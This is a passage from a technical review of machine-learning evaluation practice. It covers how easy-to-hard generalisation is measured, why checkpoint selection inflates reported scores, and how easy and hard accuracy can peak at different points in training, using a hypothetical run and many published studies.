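These new scores are the proper baseline. After ordinary reinforcement learning on 501 other hard MATH problems, the model solved 10.8% of the 2,885 problems at least once, which is well above the recorded zero but slightly below the untrained model's new score. In projected distillation, the method that Deshmukh and colleagues propose, a stronger model corrects the student's failed attempts with as few changes as possible, and the student learns from the corrections. This method raised the share solved at least once from 15.0% to 35.4% on the 127 problems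 and from 11.4% to 15.4% on the 2,885.

Deshmukh and colleagues saved five checkpoints per run and reported the trained models' peak score in each column, but they evaluated the base model only once. This matters little for projected distillation on the 2,885 problems, because accuracy per attempt rose by 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.1, and taking the best of five checkpoints should inflate the score by at most about 0.1 points. The reinforcement learning result on the 127 problems is less certain. Accuracy rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, a gain of seven problems, and choosing the best of five checkpoints could account for some of them.

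Another comparison in the same paper lists the untrained model at 0.000 on 122 hard GSM8K problems. The omission is minor there, since untrained models averaged about 1% in these tests and the best trained model reached 56%. But that model was trained on the same 122 problems, so the 56% measures how well it learned them rather than its ability to generalise.

The same precaution applies to the invented run, whose base model scores 30% on the hard set. If the developer calculated that score from the same attempts used to choose the questions, part of the final 2-point gain would have appeared without training. Scoring the base model on new attempts would remove this bias and take no more compute than scoring one extra checkpoint.

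### The supervision gap recovered

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reported some of the most optimistic results on easy-to-hard generalisation. The researchers compared three versions of the same model on hard questions: one that had learned from easy examples, one that had learned from hard examples and one that had seen no examples. From these they calculated the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

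SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised),

where each term is an accuracy on the hard set. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means that they did not help at all. The formula resembles the performance gap recovered of Burns and colleagues, but its lower baseline is the strong model without examples instead of a weaker supervisor. The two can differ a lot, because a strong model without any training often beats a weak one that has had it.

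The main results came from Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that is now several generations old. On most datasets and measures of difficulty, the SGR was between 70 and 100%. The main experiments used eight or ten worked examples in the prompt and involved no training, so checkpoint selection cannot have inflated these figures. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and fine-tuned a small number of added weights, using 160 examples for each. Fine-tuning gave similar results on three of the four datasets, but easy-to-hard generalisation was weaker on GSM8K.

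A wider gap in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college science and mathematics questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

The researchers suggested that the ten easy examples encouraged the model to use knowledge it already had, and that this worked about equally well at every difficulty. They did not claim that the examples taught the model new skills, and they could not rule out that it had seen some of the test questions before.

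Like the performance gap recovered, the SGR magnifies the effect of using the peak when its denominator is small. If training on hard questions would bring the model in the invented run to 40%, the SGR is 20% at the final checkpoint and 80% at the peak. An SGR of 80% would be well within the range that the 2024 paper found, while 20% would contradict it.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues (November 2025) tested the claim on a finer scale. They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one of the ten difficulty bins at a time and tested them on the other nine. They repeated this for six benchmarks and measured how much fine-tuning changed each model's accuracy.

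Gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and when the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse on those of medium or higher difficulty. Transfer from hard bins to easy ones was also limited. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest bins made models worse at the easiest ones.

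Training on ARC had almost no effect on accuracy, whichever difficulty bin the researchers used. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between difficulties, while the Llama models showed hardly any.

The result from a single combination of training and test bins is weak evidence. Each GSM8K bin has about 132 questions, so scores have a standard error of about 4 points, and all runs used the same seed. The evidence that transfer shrinks comes from the pattern across many combinations, which recurs in models of different sizes.

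### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Human labels are a poor measure of how difficult questions are for models, so a "hard" set may contain many questions that are easy for a model. Two or three broad groups also show the effect of distance between training and test difficulty less clearly than ten bins do. Finally, six benchmarks are less likely than a few to share a peculiarity.

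The first reason is probably not sufficient. The 2024 paper also used a model-based measure of difficulty, which was how badly smaller models predicted the answers after different amounts of training. The SGR was high on that measure too. But the paper's easy and hard groups were the bottom and top 30% of the range, so they were closer together on average than the first and tenth bins.

The two studies also used different measures. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, 61.5% after easy training and 62% after hard training. Easy training achieves 1.5 of the 2 points gained from hard training, so the SGR is 75%, which suggests strong generalisation. Kordi and colleagues' table would show the same result as a gain of only 1.5 points. The results on ARC may be an example of this. The 2024 paper found no difference between easy and hard examples, which is consistent with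 Kordi and colleagues finding almost no gain from either.

The starting models differed as well. The main experiments with Llama 2 used a version that had not been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples of any difficulty could show it what kind of answer to give. Kordi and colleagues began with models that already followed instructions and so had less to gain from such examples. They then updated all the weights for five epochs on a narrow range of questions, which can more easily make a model lose abilities than ten examples in a prompt can.

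These differences do not fully resolve the conflict. On MMLU-Pro, training near the difficulty of the test questions clearly helped more than training far below it, so the SGR would be low there too. But both studies found that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows, and the 2024 results are best read as evidence about moderate gaps and light training. An experiment that used the same models, both measures of difficulty and a hard-trained reference in every comparison could show how much each difference contributes to the conflict.

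### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard questions

More recent comparisons use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, nothing distinguishes them and the question teaches nothing. With eight answers and a success rate of q, the probability of a mixed group is

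1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

This is 99% for q = 0.5, 34% for q = 0.05 or q = 0.95, and 8% for q = 0.01. Very easy questions are therefore as uninformative as very hard ones.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO to train models on the hardest, easiest, medium-difficulty or a random tenth of the available questions. The table shows the gains on the GSM8K test.

| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
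|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

*Gains in percentage points.*

Training on the hardest questions gave the largest gain for every model, though for Llama the choice of difficulty made little difference. Pikus and colleagues attribute the advantage to mixed groups. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest questions had answers of differing quality, compared with 4% on the easiest. They estimated difficulty on GSM8K from only five attempts per question, and a model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 0.17 probability of failing all five. The hardest tenth therefore probably contained many questions that were only moderately hard, which suits GRPO.

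However, much of the improvement may have been the recovery of an ability that the models already had. In tests by Pikus and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 371 of 1,000 GSM8K training questions correctly less than a quarter of the time, so its average accuracy on the 1,000 questions was at most 72%. Deshmukh and colleagues measured 94.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B on the full training set. They also measured 93.4% on the test set without training, more than the 86% it reached in the other study after training on the questions it had got wrong. Pikus and colleagues used a compressed version of the model, and the two teams may have used different prompts or length limits, which could explain the lower scores.

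To test generalisation to much harder problems, Pikus and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the 15 questions of the AIME 2025-I, an American mathematics competition. The model trained on the hardest questions scored 40.0%, while the base model and the models trained on easy or random questions scored 33.3%. This is a difference of one question, six against five, though Pikus and colleagues call it a meaningful improvement. The scores are pass@8, which counts a question as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right, so a model that solves a question in 5% of its attempts has a 34% chance of passing it. The models trained on easy and random questions solved some questions that the base model missed and missed others that it solved, but their totals stayed the same, so a change of one question is no evidence of better generalisation.

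In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for smaller models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five difficulty levels. The model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 21.5% after training on levels 1 to 3 and 18.7% after training on all five. The corresponding scores were 38.4% and 36.6% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 46.9% and 47.0% for the one with 3 billion.

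The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on the easier problems than after training on all levels, even on the levels left out of the easier training (29.0% against 24.9% on level 4, and 14.9% against 12.5% on level 5). The easier training used only about 45% as many steps, so the shorter run might have explained the advantage. To check this, Yadav and colleagues trained on a random sample of all levels, equal in size to the easier set, and got a worse model than with the full data. The easier and full training still differed in reward scale as well as in questions, because correct answers to harder problems earned larger rewards.

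Mixed groups, which contain both correct and failed attempts at a question, could explain why the two studies differ. A larger model sometimes solves a hard GSM8K problem and can learn from the contrast with its failures, but a very small model almost never solves a level 5 problem, so it learns little from trying. The advice to train on hard questions and the advice to train on easy ones may therefore both amount to training on questions that the model solves some of the time.

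The studies also sampled answers differently. Yadav and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word and so gives one answer per question. If a model solves each question in a set in 5% of random attempts, but its greedy answer is always wrong, its greedy accuracy would be 0%, its average accuracy over single attempts 5%, its pass@8 34% and its pass@16 56%. Training could raise greedy accuracy by making a correct answer that the model already gave sometimes the one that greedy decoding produces, and pass@8 might not change. Comparisons between papers need the same sampling method as well as the same questions.

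If a developer has n attempts per question, of which c are right, a standard estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one. With n equal to k it can only be 0 or 1 for each question, so additional attempts make it less noisy.

### Four patterns of change

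After training a model on easy examples, a developer can compare how its accuracy changes on the easy and hard held-out sets. Each pattern of changes has a usual interpretation and at least one other explanation.

| Change | Usual reading | Rival explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | The skill carries over to harder questions | The model learned the answer format, or recalls questions it had memorised | Give the base model a few examples of the format |
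| Only easy rises | The skill stays at the trained difficulty | Hard accuracy is near its floor, or long answers are cut off | Add questions of medium difficulty and read unfinished answers |
| Only hard rises | Easy training brought out skills needed for harder questions | Easy accuracy is at its ceiling, or the hard set consists of the base model's unlucky failures | Score the base model again on new attempts |
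| Easy rises, hard falls | The model specialised and lost other skills | The fall is chance, or answers became too short for hard problems | Retest on more hard questions and compare answer lengths |

*Possible readings of accuracy changes after training on easy questions.*

Ceilings and floors are a problem because the same improvement in ability changes accuracy by different amounts depending on question difficulty. In the Rasch model, raising ability (θ) by 1 takes a model from 50 to 73% on some questions, but only from 2 to 5% on much harder ones and from 95 to 98% on much easier ones. A model can therefore improve while its score on a very hard set barely changes.

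Floor effects cannot explain the small gain on hard questions in the invented run. Easy accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, which corresponds to an increase in θ of 0.67 if the easy questions are all equally difficult. The same increase would raise hard accuracy from 30% to about 46%. Hard accuracy peaks at only 38% and ends at 32%, so the model improved less on hard questions than we would expect from a general rise in ability.

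A limit on answer length can artificially keep accuracy near zero. Deshmukh and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B needed about 805 tokens for a typical competition problem. When they limited answers to 700 tokens, accuracy on the hard set stayed near zero during training, and accuracy on held-out questions fell from 39% to 16% because the model was learning from unfinished solutions. Someone who saw only the two accuracy curves might have concluded that the method destroyed mathematical ability. Kordi and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens per answer, which may have hidden some transfer to problems that need long solutions.

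Answer format can affect transfer in either direction. Kordi and colleagues found that training on the solutions supplied with MATH lowered every model's accuracy, so they used correct solutions in the models' own style instead. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% on MATH problems with numerical answers after training on the simpler GSM8K, compared with 39.0% after training on all levels of MATH. The difference may reflect easy-to-hard generalisation or practice with the test's format, since GSM8K also has only numerical answers. The smallest model did worse after GSM8K training, which suggests that format alone was not enough.

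The 2024 paper controlled for format by also giving the model trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model is unlikely to have learned only how to present an answer.

Memorised questions are harder to exclude. A base model may have seen a hard question and its answer before fine-tuning, and training on easy questions may merely prompt it to recall the answer. Deshmukh and colleagues checked for overlap with their training source, MATH, and removed a test problem if one MATH training problem contained at least 60% of its 13-word phrases and had the same answer. This excluded 410 problems from older AIME competitions and 474 from another collection. The check could not detect test questions that appeared in the base model's much larger original training text, so only newly written or private test questions would rule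 out memorisation.

### Difficulty is only one way for questions to differ

A model can do well on harder questions and still fail when something other than difficulty changes. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on equal numbers of photographs that were easy, medium or hard for the base model. They tested them on similar photographs and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects.

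| Training photographs | Similar photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 |

*Change in accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.*

Training on medium and hard photographs was equally useful when the test photographs were similar to the training ones, but training on hard photographs greatly reduced performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. Lu and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had tested only on similar photographs. The training photographs were selected based on the model's failures, but the test images were not, so regression to the mean cannot explain these changes.

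*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) criticised the datasets that researchers usually use to test easy-to-hard methods. In these datasets, the truth of an answer is often the feature that stands out most to the model, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Real tasks beyond human ability may have none of these properties.

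In one test, a model had to tell correct solutions to GSM8K problems from incorrect ones, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2, so the drop in accuracy seems to depend on how salient the irrelevant feature is to the model.

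The easy-to-hard method in these tests was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on more complicated material. On computer commands, it ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% for guessing. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that features such as answer length misled the unsupervised methods even when harmless and malicious commands were equally common.

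Another test mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but the methods were often about equally confident in both. Accuracy on a hard set would not reveal this, because the set includes only questions with known answers.

These experiments tested prompts and probes but not supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show that fine-tuning on easy questions would fail in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics. Their results give reason to doubt that success on standard datasets will carry over to unsupervised tasks, but they do not measure how much performance would fall.

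The scheduling problems of Lin and colleagues show the limits of a difficulty scale more directly. Transfer from graphs and code to text was poor even though the number of steps and their dependencies stayed the same. This happened across three model families and four training methods. Lin and colleagues did not test harder problems separately, but a model could generalise very well from easy problems to a hard set of larger graphs and still fail when a person described a small problem in words.

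The order of training also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graph problems for 40 steps and then on text problems for 40 scored 78.2% on the text problems. Training on text alone for 80 steps gave 69.8%, and training on text first and graphs second gave 43.1%. The two runs that used both kinds of problem had the same number of steps and the same levels of difficulty.

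## Whether easy and hard accuracy peak at the same checkpoint

In the invented run, checkpoint 8 has the highest accuracy on easy questions (83%) but scores 31% on hard ones. Checkpoint 4 has the highest accuracy on hard questions (38%) but scores 80% on easy ones. A paper that reports 83% and 38% is therefore combining scores from two different checkpoints.

Chance alone would usually separate the two peaks. Suppose hard accuracy never really changes during the run, so each of the ten checkpoints is equally likely to score highest on the hard set, while easy accuracy levels off and peaks somewhere between checkpoints 6 and 10. The two peaks then coincide in one run in ten, and the hard peak comes first in seven out of ten. A flat, noisy curve therefore normally peaks earlier than one that rises and levels off. To show a real separation, a study needs falls in accuracy that are too large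 to be chance or that recur in many runs.

### Robustness that appears and vanishes

An early study of this question used image models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, started from a known regularity: a model's accuracy on one set of photographs predicts its accuracy on a somewhat different set. The relation is close to a straight line once each accuracy a is converted to logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

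effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β is the fitted prediction. For the CIFAR-10 photographs and a newer set called CIFAR-10.1,

logit(β(x)) = 0.832 · logit(x) − 0.474.

The formula predicts 79.5% on the new photographs for a model with 90% on the old ones, and 87.8% for a model with 95%.

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. In models pretrained on large image collections, it rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then shrank. By the end, it had vanished on two of the four new test sets, though some remained on the other two. Models trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness. The researchers tried to preserve it by mixing in pretraining images and by varying the difficulty of the examples, but neither worked.

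Accuracy on the new photographs kept rising along with accuracy on the old ones, but more slowly than the formula predicts. A model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old photographs and from 83% to 88% on the new ones would lose nearly all its effective robustness, which would fall from 3.5 points to 0.2. A developer who wanted the most accurate model would still keep the late checkpoint.

### Early peaks in language models

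Researchers have since found cases in language models where out-of-distribution accuracy itself falls. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems for ten epochs. Their paper, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, describes over-memorisation, in which the model assigns lower and lower probability to the reference solutions to test questions (its perplexity rises) but still answers about as many questions correctly. They compared several ways of picking an epoch, using LoRA and PiSSA, two methods that train a small number of weights.

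| Rule for picking the epoch | LoRA: epoch | In-dist. (%) | Out-of-dist. (%) | PiSSA: epoch | In-dist. (%) | Out-of-dist. (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in-distribution test accuracy | 9 | 53.0 | 67.9 | 10 | 51.4 | 65.5 |
| Best out-of-distribution test accuracy | 1 | 51.3 | 71.3 | 1 | 48.6 | 68.0 |
| Lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 51.7 | 70.6 | 2 | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| Highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0 | 67.9 | 10 | 51.4 | 65.5 |

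The peaks are eight or nine epochs apart. Reporting both for LoRA would give 53.0% and 71.3%, a combination that no epoch achieved.

However, these out-of-distribution questions were mostly not harder. In a comparison of epochs 3 and 10, the model scored higher on three of the six out-of-distribution sets than on GSM8K, which counted as in-distribution. The largest fall was from 17.9 to 12.0% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected format. Accuracy on the Minerva problems rose slightly, from 27.4 to 29.2%. The study is good evidence that long training can hurt performance on unfamiliar questions, but it gives little evidence about its effect on hard ones.

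Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. For a Llama model, accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of about 1,100 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

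The test had only 234 questions, so the position of a peak is uncertain. In one series of checkpoints from a Qwen model, accuracy under the training rule rose from 20 to 68%. Accuracy under the new rule peaked at 19.7% at checkpoint 100 and ended at 12.8% at checkpoint 1,600, but the second-highest score, 18.0%, came at checkpoint 1,300. The standard deviation of the 16 scores is 2.2 points, close to the standard error of a single score, which is about 2.4. There may be a downward trend, but the peak could lie almost anywhere. The fall is clearer in a second series, from 16.2 to 4.7%, or about four standard errors, but checkpoints 100 and 300 tied for the highest score.

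Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on a public collection of reasoning examples. Average accuracy on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 51.1% for the larger model and from 46.4% to 42.0% for the smaller one. The scores listed as the out-of-distribution maximum match those of the models before fine-tuning, so the average was highest before fine-tuning and fell from the start.

Repeated runs make the pattern more convincing in biology. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained models to predict how a genetic variant leads to disease. Averaged over three seeds, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar molecular networks rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16, while its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell to 68% by 32. In a separate test on proteins,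 they trained for only one epoch and increased the number of examples. Out-of-distribution performance levelled off but did not fall. The decline may therefore come more from repeating examples than from the amount of training.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports one example in which out-of-distribution accuracy peaked about a fifth of the way through training, though it found that peak by scoring the checkpoints on the out-of-distribution questions themselves. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that accuracy on image sets with unfamiliar categories, such as bird species, peaked before the selected checkpoint. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution gains widened during reinforcement learning and then stabilised, which can happen even if neither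 accuracy falls.

### A late peak on unfamiliar tasks

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning, and tested them on programming and science as well as mathematics. On several of the unfamiliar tasks, accuracy first fell, then rose above its starting level. After eight epochs, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. A developer who stopped after one epoch would have seen much smaller gains and might have concluded that the training did not generalise.

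Ren and colleagues also produced a late fall in accuracy. When they doubled the learning rate, did not reduce it towards the end, and trained for 16 epochs, accuracy dropped on mathematics and most unfamiliar tasks. Training for 16 epochs did not cause this drop when they used the original learning rate and reduced it gradually. Training on lower-quality solutions also cut programming accuracy from 37.5% to 20.4%.

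The disagreement probably depends partly on how the training task relates to the test. In the card game, the new rule contradicts the training rule, so a model that learns more firmly to count a king as 10 will more often get the new version wrong. Jin and colleagues observed this error becoming more common. The mathematics training used by Ren and colleagues does not contradict what a programming task requires, and habits such as checking intermediate results are useful for both. Accuracy may also decline less in image models. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that accuracy on other styles of image was less prone to decline during fine-tuning than resistance to deliberately altered images.

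None of these studies changed difficulty alone. Harder questions of the same kind usually follow the same rules as easy ones, so the card game is a poor model for easy-to-hard generalisation. The results of Ren and colleagues may be a closer match, and they give no reason to expect hard accuracy to peak early.

### Choosing a checkpoint without hard labels

If easy and hard accuracy peak at different checkpoints, a developer with no labelled hard questions needs another way to choose a checkpoint. The simplest is to pick the one with the highest accuracy on easy questions, which assumes that the same checkpoint is best on both sets. That assumption fails in the invented run, and it failed for Ruan and colleagues, whose validation accuracy was highest at late epochs that did badly on unfamiliar questions.

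Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose validation perplexity stays within a certain range. Their table gives this mixed support. With LoRA, choosing by perplexity alone lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.3 points and raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 2.7 points. With PiSSA, it lowered in-distribution accuracy by 3 points with no out-of-distribution gain. They also tried averaging the weights of epochs 3 and 10 to avoid choosing between them. The merged model beat both on GSM8K, and on the out-of-distribution sets it scored 1.2 points higher than epoch 3 and 3.3 points higher than epoch 10.

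A second option is to choose the checkpoint using questions of middle difficulty. A developer with labelled questions from levels 1 to 3 could train on levels 1 and 2, find the best stopping point on level 3, and hope that it also suits level 5. This assumes that the ranking of checkpoints changes gradually with difficulty. That is a reasonable guess, because Kordi and colleagues found that transfer weakened as the difficulty gap widened, but they did not test it for choosing checkpoints. The developer also cannot train on the level 3 questions. Adding them back afterwards would require a new run, which may have a different best stopping point.

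The developer could also choose a checkpoint using hard questions from another subject. For example, they could choose the checkpoint that scores highest on competition mathematics, where the answers are known, and use it on unsolved problems in biology. This works only if the same checkpoints do best on hard questions in both subjects. If the mathematics peak comes from practice with mathematical notation, it will be a bad guide to biology.

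### How the selection rule changed a ranking

Researchers in domain generalisation have faced this problem for longer. They train a model on several sources of data, called domains, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on one it has never seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. For each algorithm and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of training settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose among the settings in three ways:

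- **Training-domain validation:** use held-out examples from the training domains. This corresponds to choosing on easy questions.
- **Leave-one-domain-out:** train without one of the training domains, test on it, and repeat for each. Choosing on a middle difficulty resembles this rule.
- **Test-domain validation:** use labelled examples from the test domain, which is oracle selection.

The table shows four of the nine algorithms. ERM is ordinary training on all domains together, and the others add terms meant to help the model ignore differences between domains.

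| Algorithm | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 (3rd) | 63.8 (4th) | 68.9 (6th) |
| CORAL | 67.2 (1st) | 63.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8 (joint 4th) | 64.7 (1st) | 69.4 (1st) |
| IRM | 66.0 (8th) | 62.9 (6th) | 69.2 (2nd) |

*Average accuracy on unseen domains (%), with rank among nine algorithms.*

A researcher could have presented IRM as better than ordinary training by using oracle selection, or as worse by using training-domain validation. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, a dataset in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains. IRM scored 51.8% there with training-domain validation and 70.2% with the oracle. On the other six datasets alone, it would have ranked last of the nine methods even with the oracle.

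Oracle selection raised the average accuracy by about 2 points. Little of this gain can be selection bias, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on one part of the test domain and measured accuracy on another. They also used each network's final checkpoint for oracle selection, so picking checkpoints with test labels could have raised accuracy further.

Leave-one-domain-out validation most resembled the real task but did worse than training-domain validation. For ERM, most of the 3-point difference again came from Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm should also specify how to choose its settings, and should label oracle results as such. They did not conclude that training-domain validation is the right rule.

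Later work has not settled the matter. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high accuracy on the training domains often did poorly on the test domain, and attributed this to misleading correlations in the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) kept training-domain validation because it leaks no test labels, but questioned whether it is the best guide and described better selection as an open research problem. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) argued against oracle comparisons because an algorithm with more adjustable settings has more ways to fit the test data. In its experiments, training-domain validation improved the results of most competing algorithms and slightly worsened those of the paper's new algorithm.

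### When the best score is not the best starting point

Sometimes the developer wants a checkpoint to train further. Many language models go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and separate teams may handle the two stages. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025; ICLR 2026), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested whether the model that scores best after fine-tuning is also best after reinforcement learning.

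A higher score after supervised training often did not lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama models, the supervised score explained only 43% of the variation in the final results. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs of supervised training, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two of those epochs. For a smaller Qwen model, supervised training raised the immediate score but lowered the final one. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick gains but worse results later.

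The loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right, both predicted the final ranking better than ordinary accuracy did. For the Llama models, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.75 for ordinary accuracy, 0.94 for the loss and 0.95 for pass@64. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reinforce, and a model that has memorised a few solution paths produces less variety. Ruan and colleagues found this loss of variety in their over-memorised models.

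With a correlation of 0.75, ordinary accuracy is still useful for identifying clearly bad models, but it is less reliable for picking the best of several good ones. The final scores that Kang and colleagues report are peaks, each the best result from at least four reinforcement learning runs with several evaluations per run. Using peaks should affect the size of the scores more than their order.

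In the card game, reinforcement learning recovered the Llama model's lost accuracy under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, well after accuracy under that rule had peaked at checkpoint 140. That checkpoint was therefore a poor place to start reinforcement learning, although few of the later models surpassed its accuracy.

The same can happen without further training. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) combined image models by averaging their weights and their predictions. When about 40% of the training labels were wrong, single models did best after about 5 epochs and the combined models after about 60.

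### Telling a difference in timing from noise

To show that the peaks really differ, a developer has to show both that the earlier checkpoint is better on hard questions and that the later one is better on easy questions. In the invented run, the evidence for the easy-set difference is fairly strong. Checkpoint 8 leads checkpoint 4 by 3 points on the easy set, with a standard error of about 0.8 points when ρ = 0.8. On the hard set, checkpoint 4 leads by 7 points with a standard error of 3. That would be good evidence if the developer had named checkpoint 4 in advance, but it had the highest of ten scores. If all ten checkpoints were equally good on hard questions, the highest-scoring one would still lead checkpoint 8 by 7 points or more in about 6% of runs.

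A larger hard set reduces this uncertainty. With about 900 questions instead of 100, the standard error of the difference would fall from 3 points to 1. The developer could also find the peak on half of the hard questions and compare the two checkpoints on the other half, as Chang and colleagues did to measure selection bias.

To show that the timing is due to the method, the developer also needs runs with several seeds, but counting how often the hard peak comes first is an inefficient way to use them. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, the hard peak comes first by chance in 70% of runs, so it would come first in all of five independent runs 17% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only if the hard peak comes first in nine runs out of nine.

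A better test is to fix two steps in advance, such as those of checkpoints 4 and 8, and average the difference in hard accuracy over the seeds. With five seeds, the standard error on the original 100 questions would fall from 3 points to about 1.3 if the checkpoints' errors are independent between runs. A developer with no steps in mind can use some of the seeds to choose them and the rest to test them. Smoother curves also help. Ranjan and colleagues found that the accuracy of single models fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, while the curves of averaged models were smooth enough to be a more reliable guide to when to stop.

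## How training runs are reported in practice, and what to report instead

Telling a real peak from luck requires extra questions or extra training runs. Researchers commonly use neither. They score every checkpoint on the benchmark, select the best one and report the same score they used to select it.

### Code that keeps the best checkpoint

Fregonara and colleagues list examples from widely used code and papers. PyTorch's official example program for training ImageNet classifiers tests the model on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. The published code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE even labels the validation images "test" in its printed messages.

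One reason is that researchers often have no other labelled questions. Benchmark organizers often withhold the official test labels, so papers on ImageNet use the validation images instead. GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes RTE, MRPC and CoLA, also keeps its test answers on a server. The team behind the language model BERT searched exhaustively for the settings that did best on GLUE's validation set (which GLUE calls the development set). On the smaller tasks, they also restarted training several times and kept the best model. The team behind RoBERTa, a later language model, kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on those same questions.

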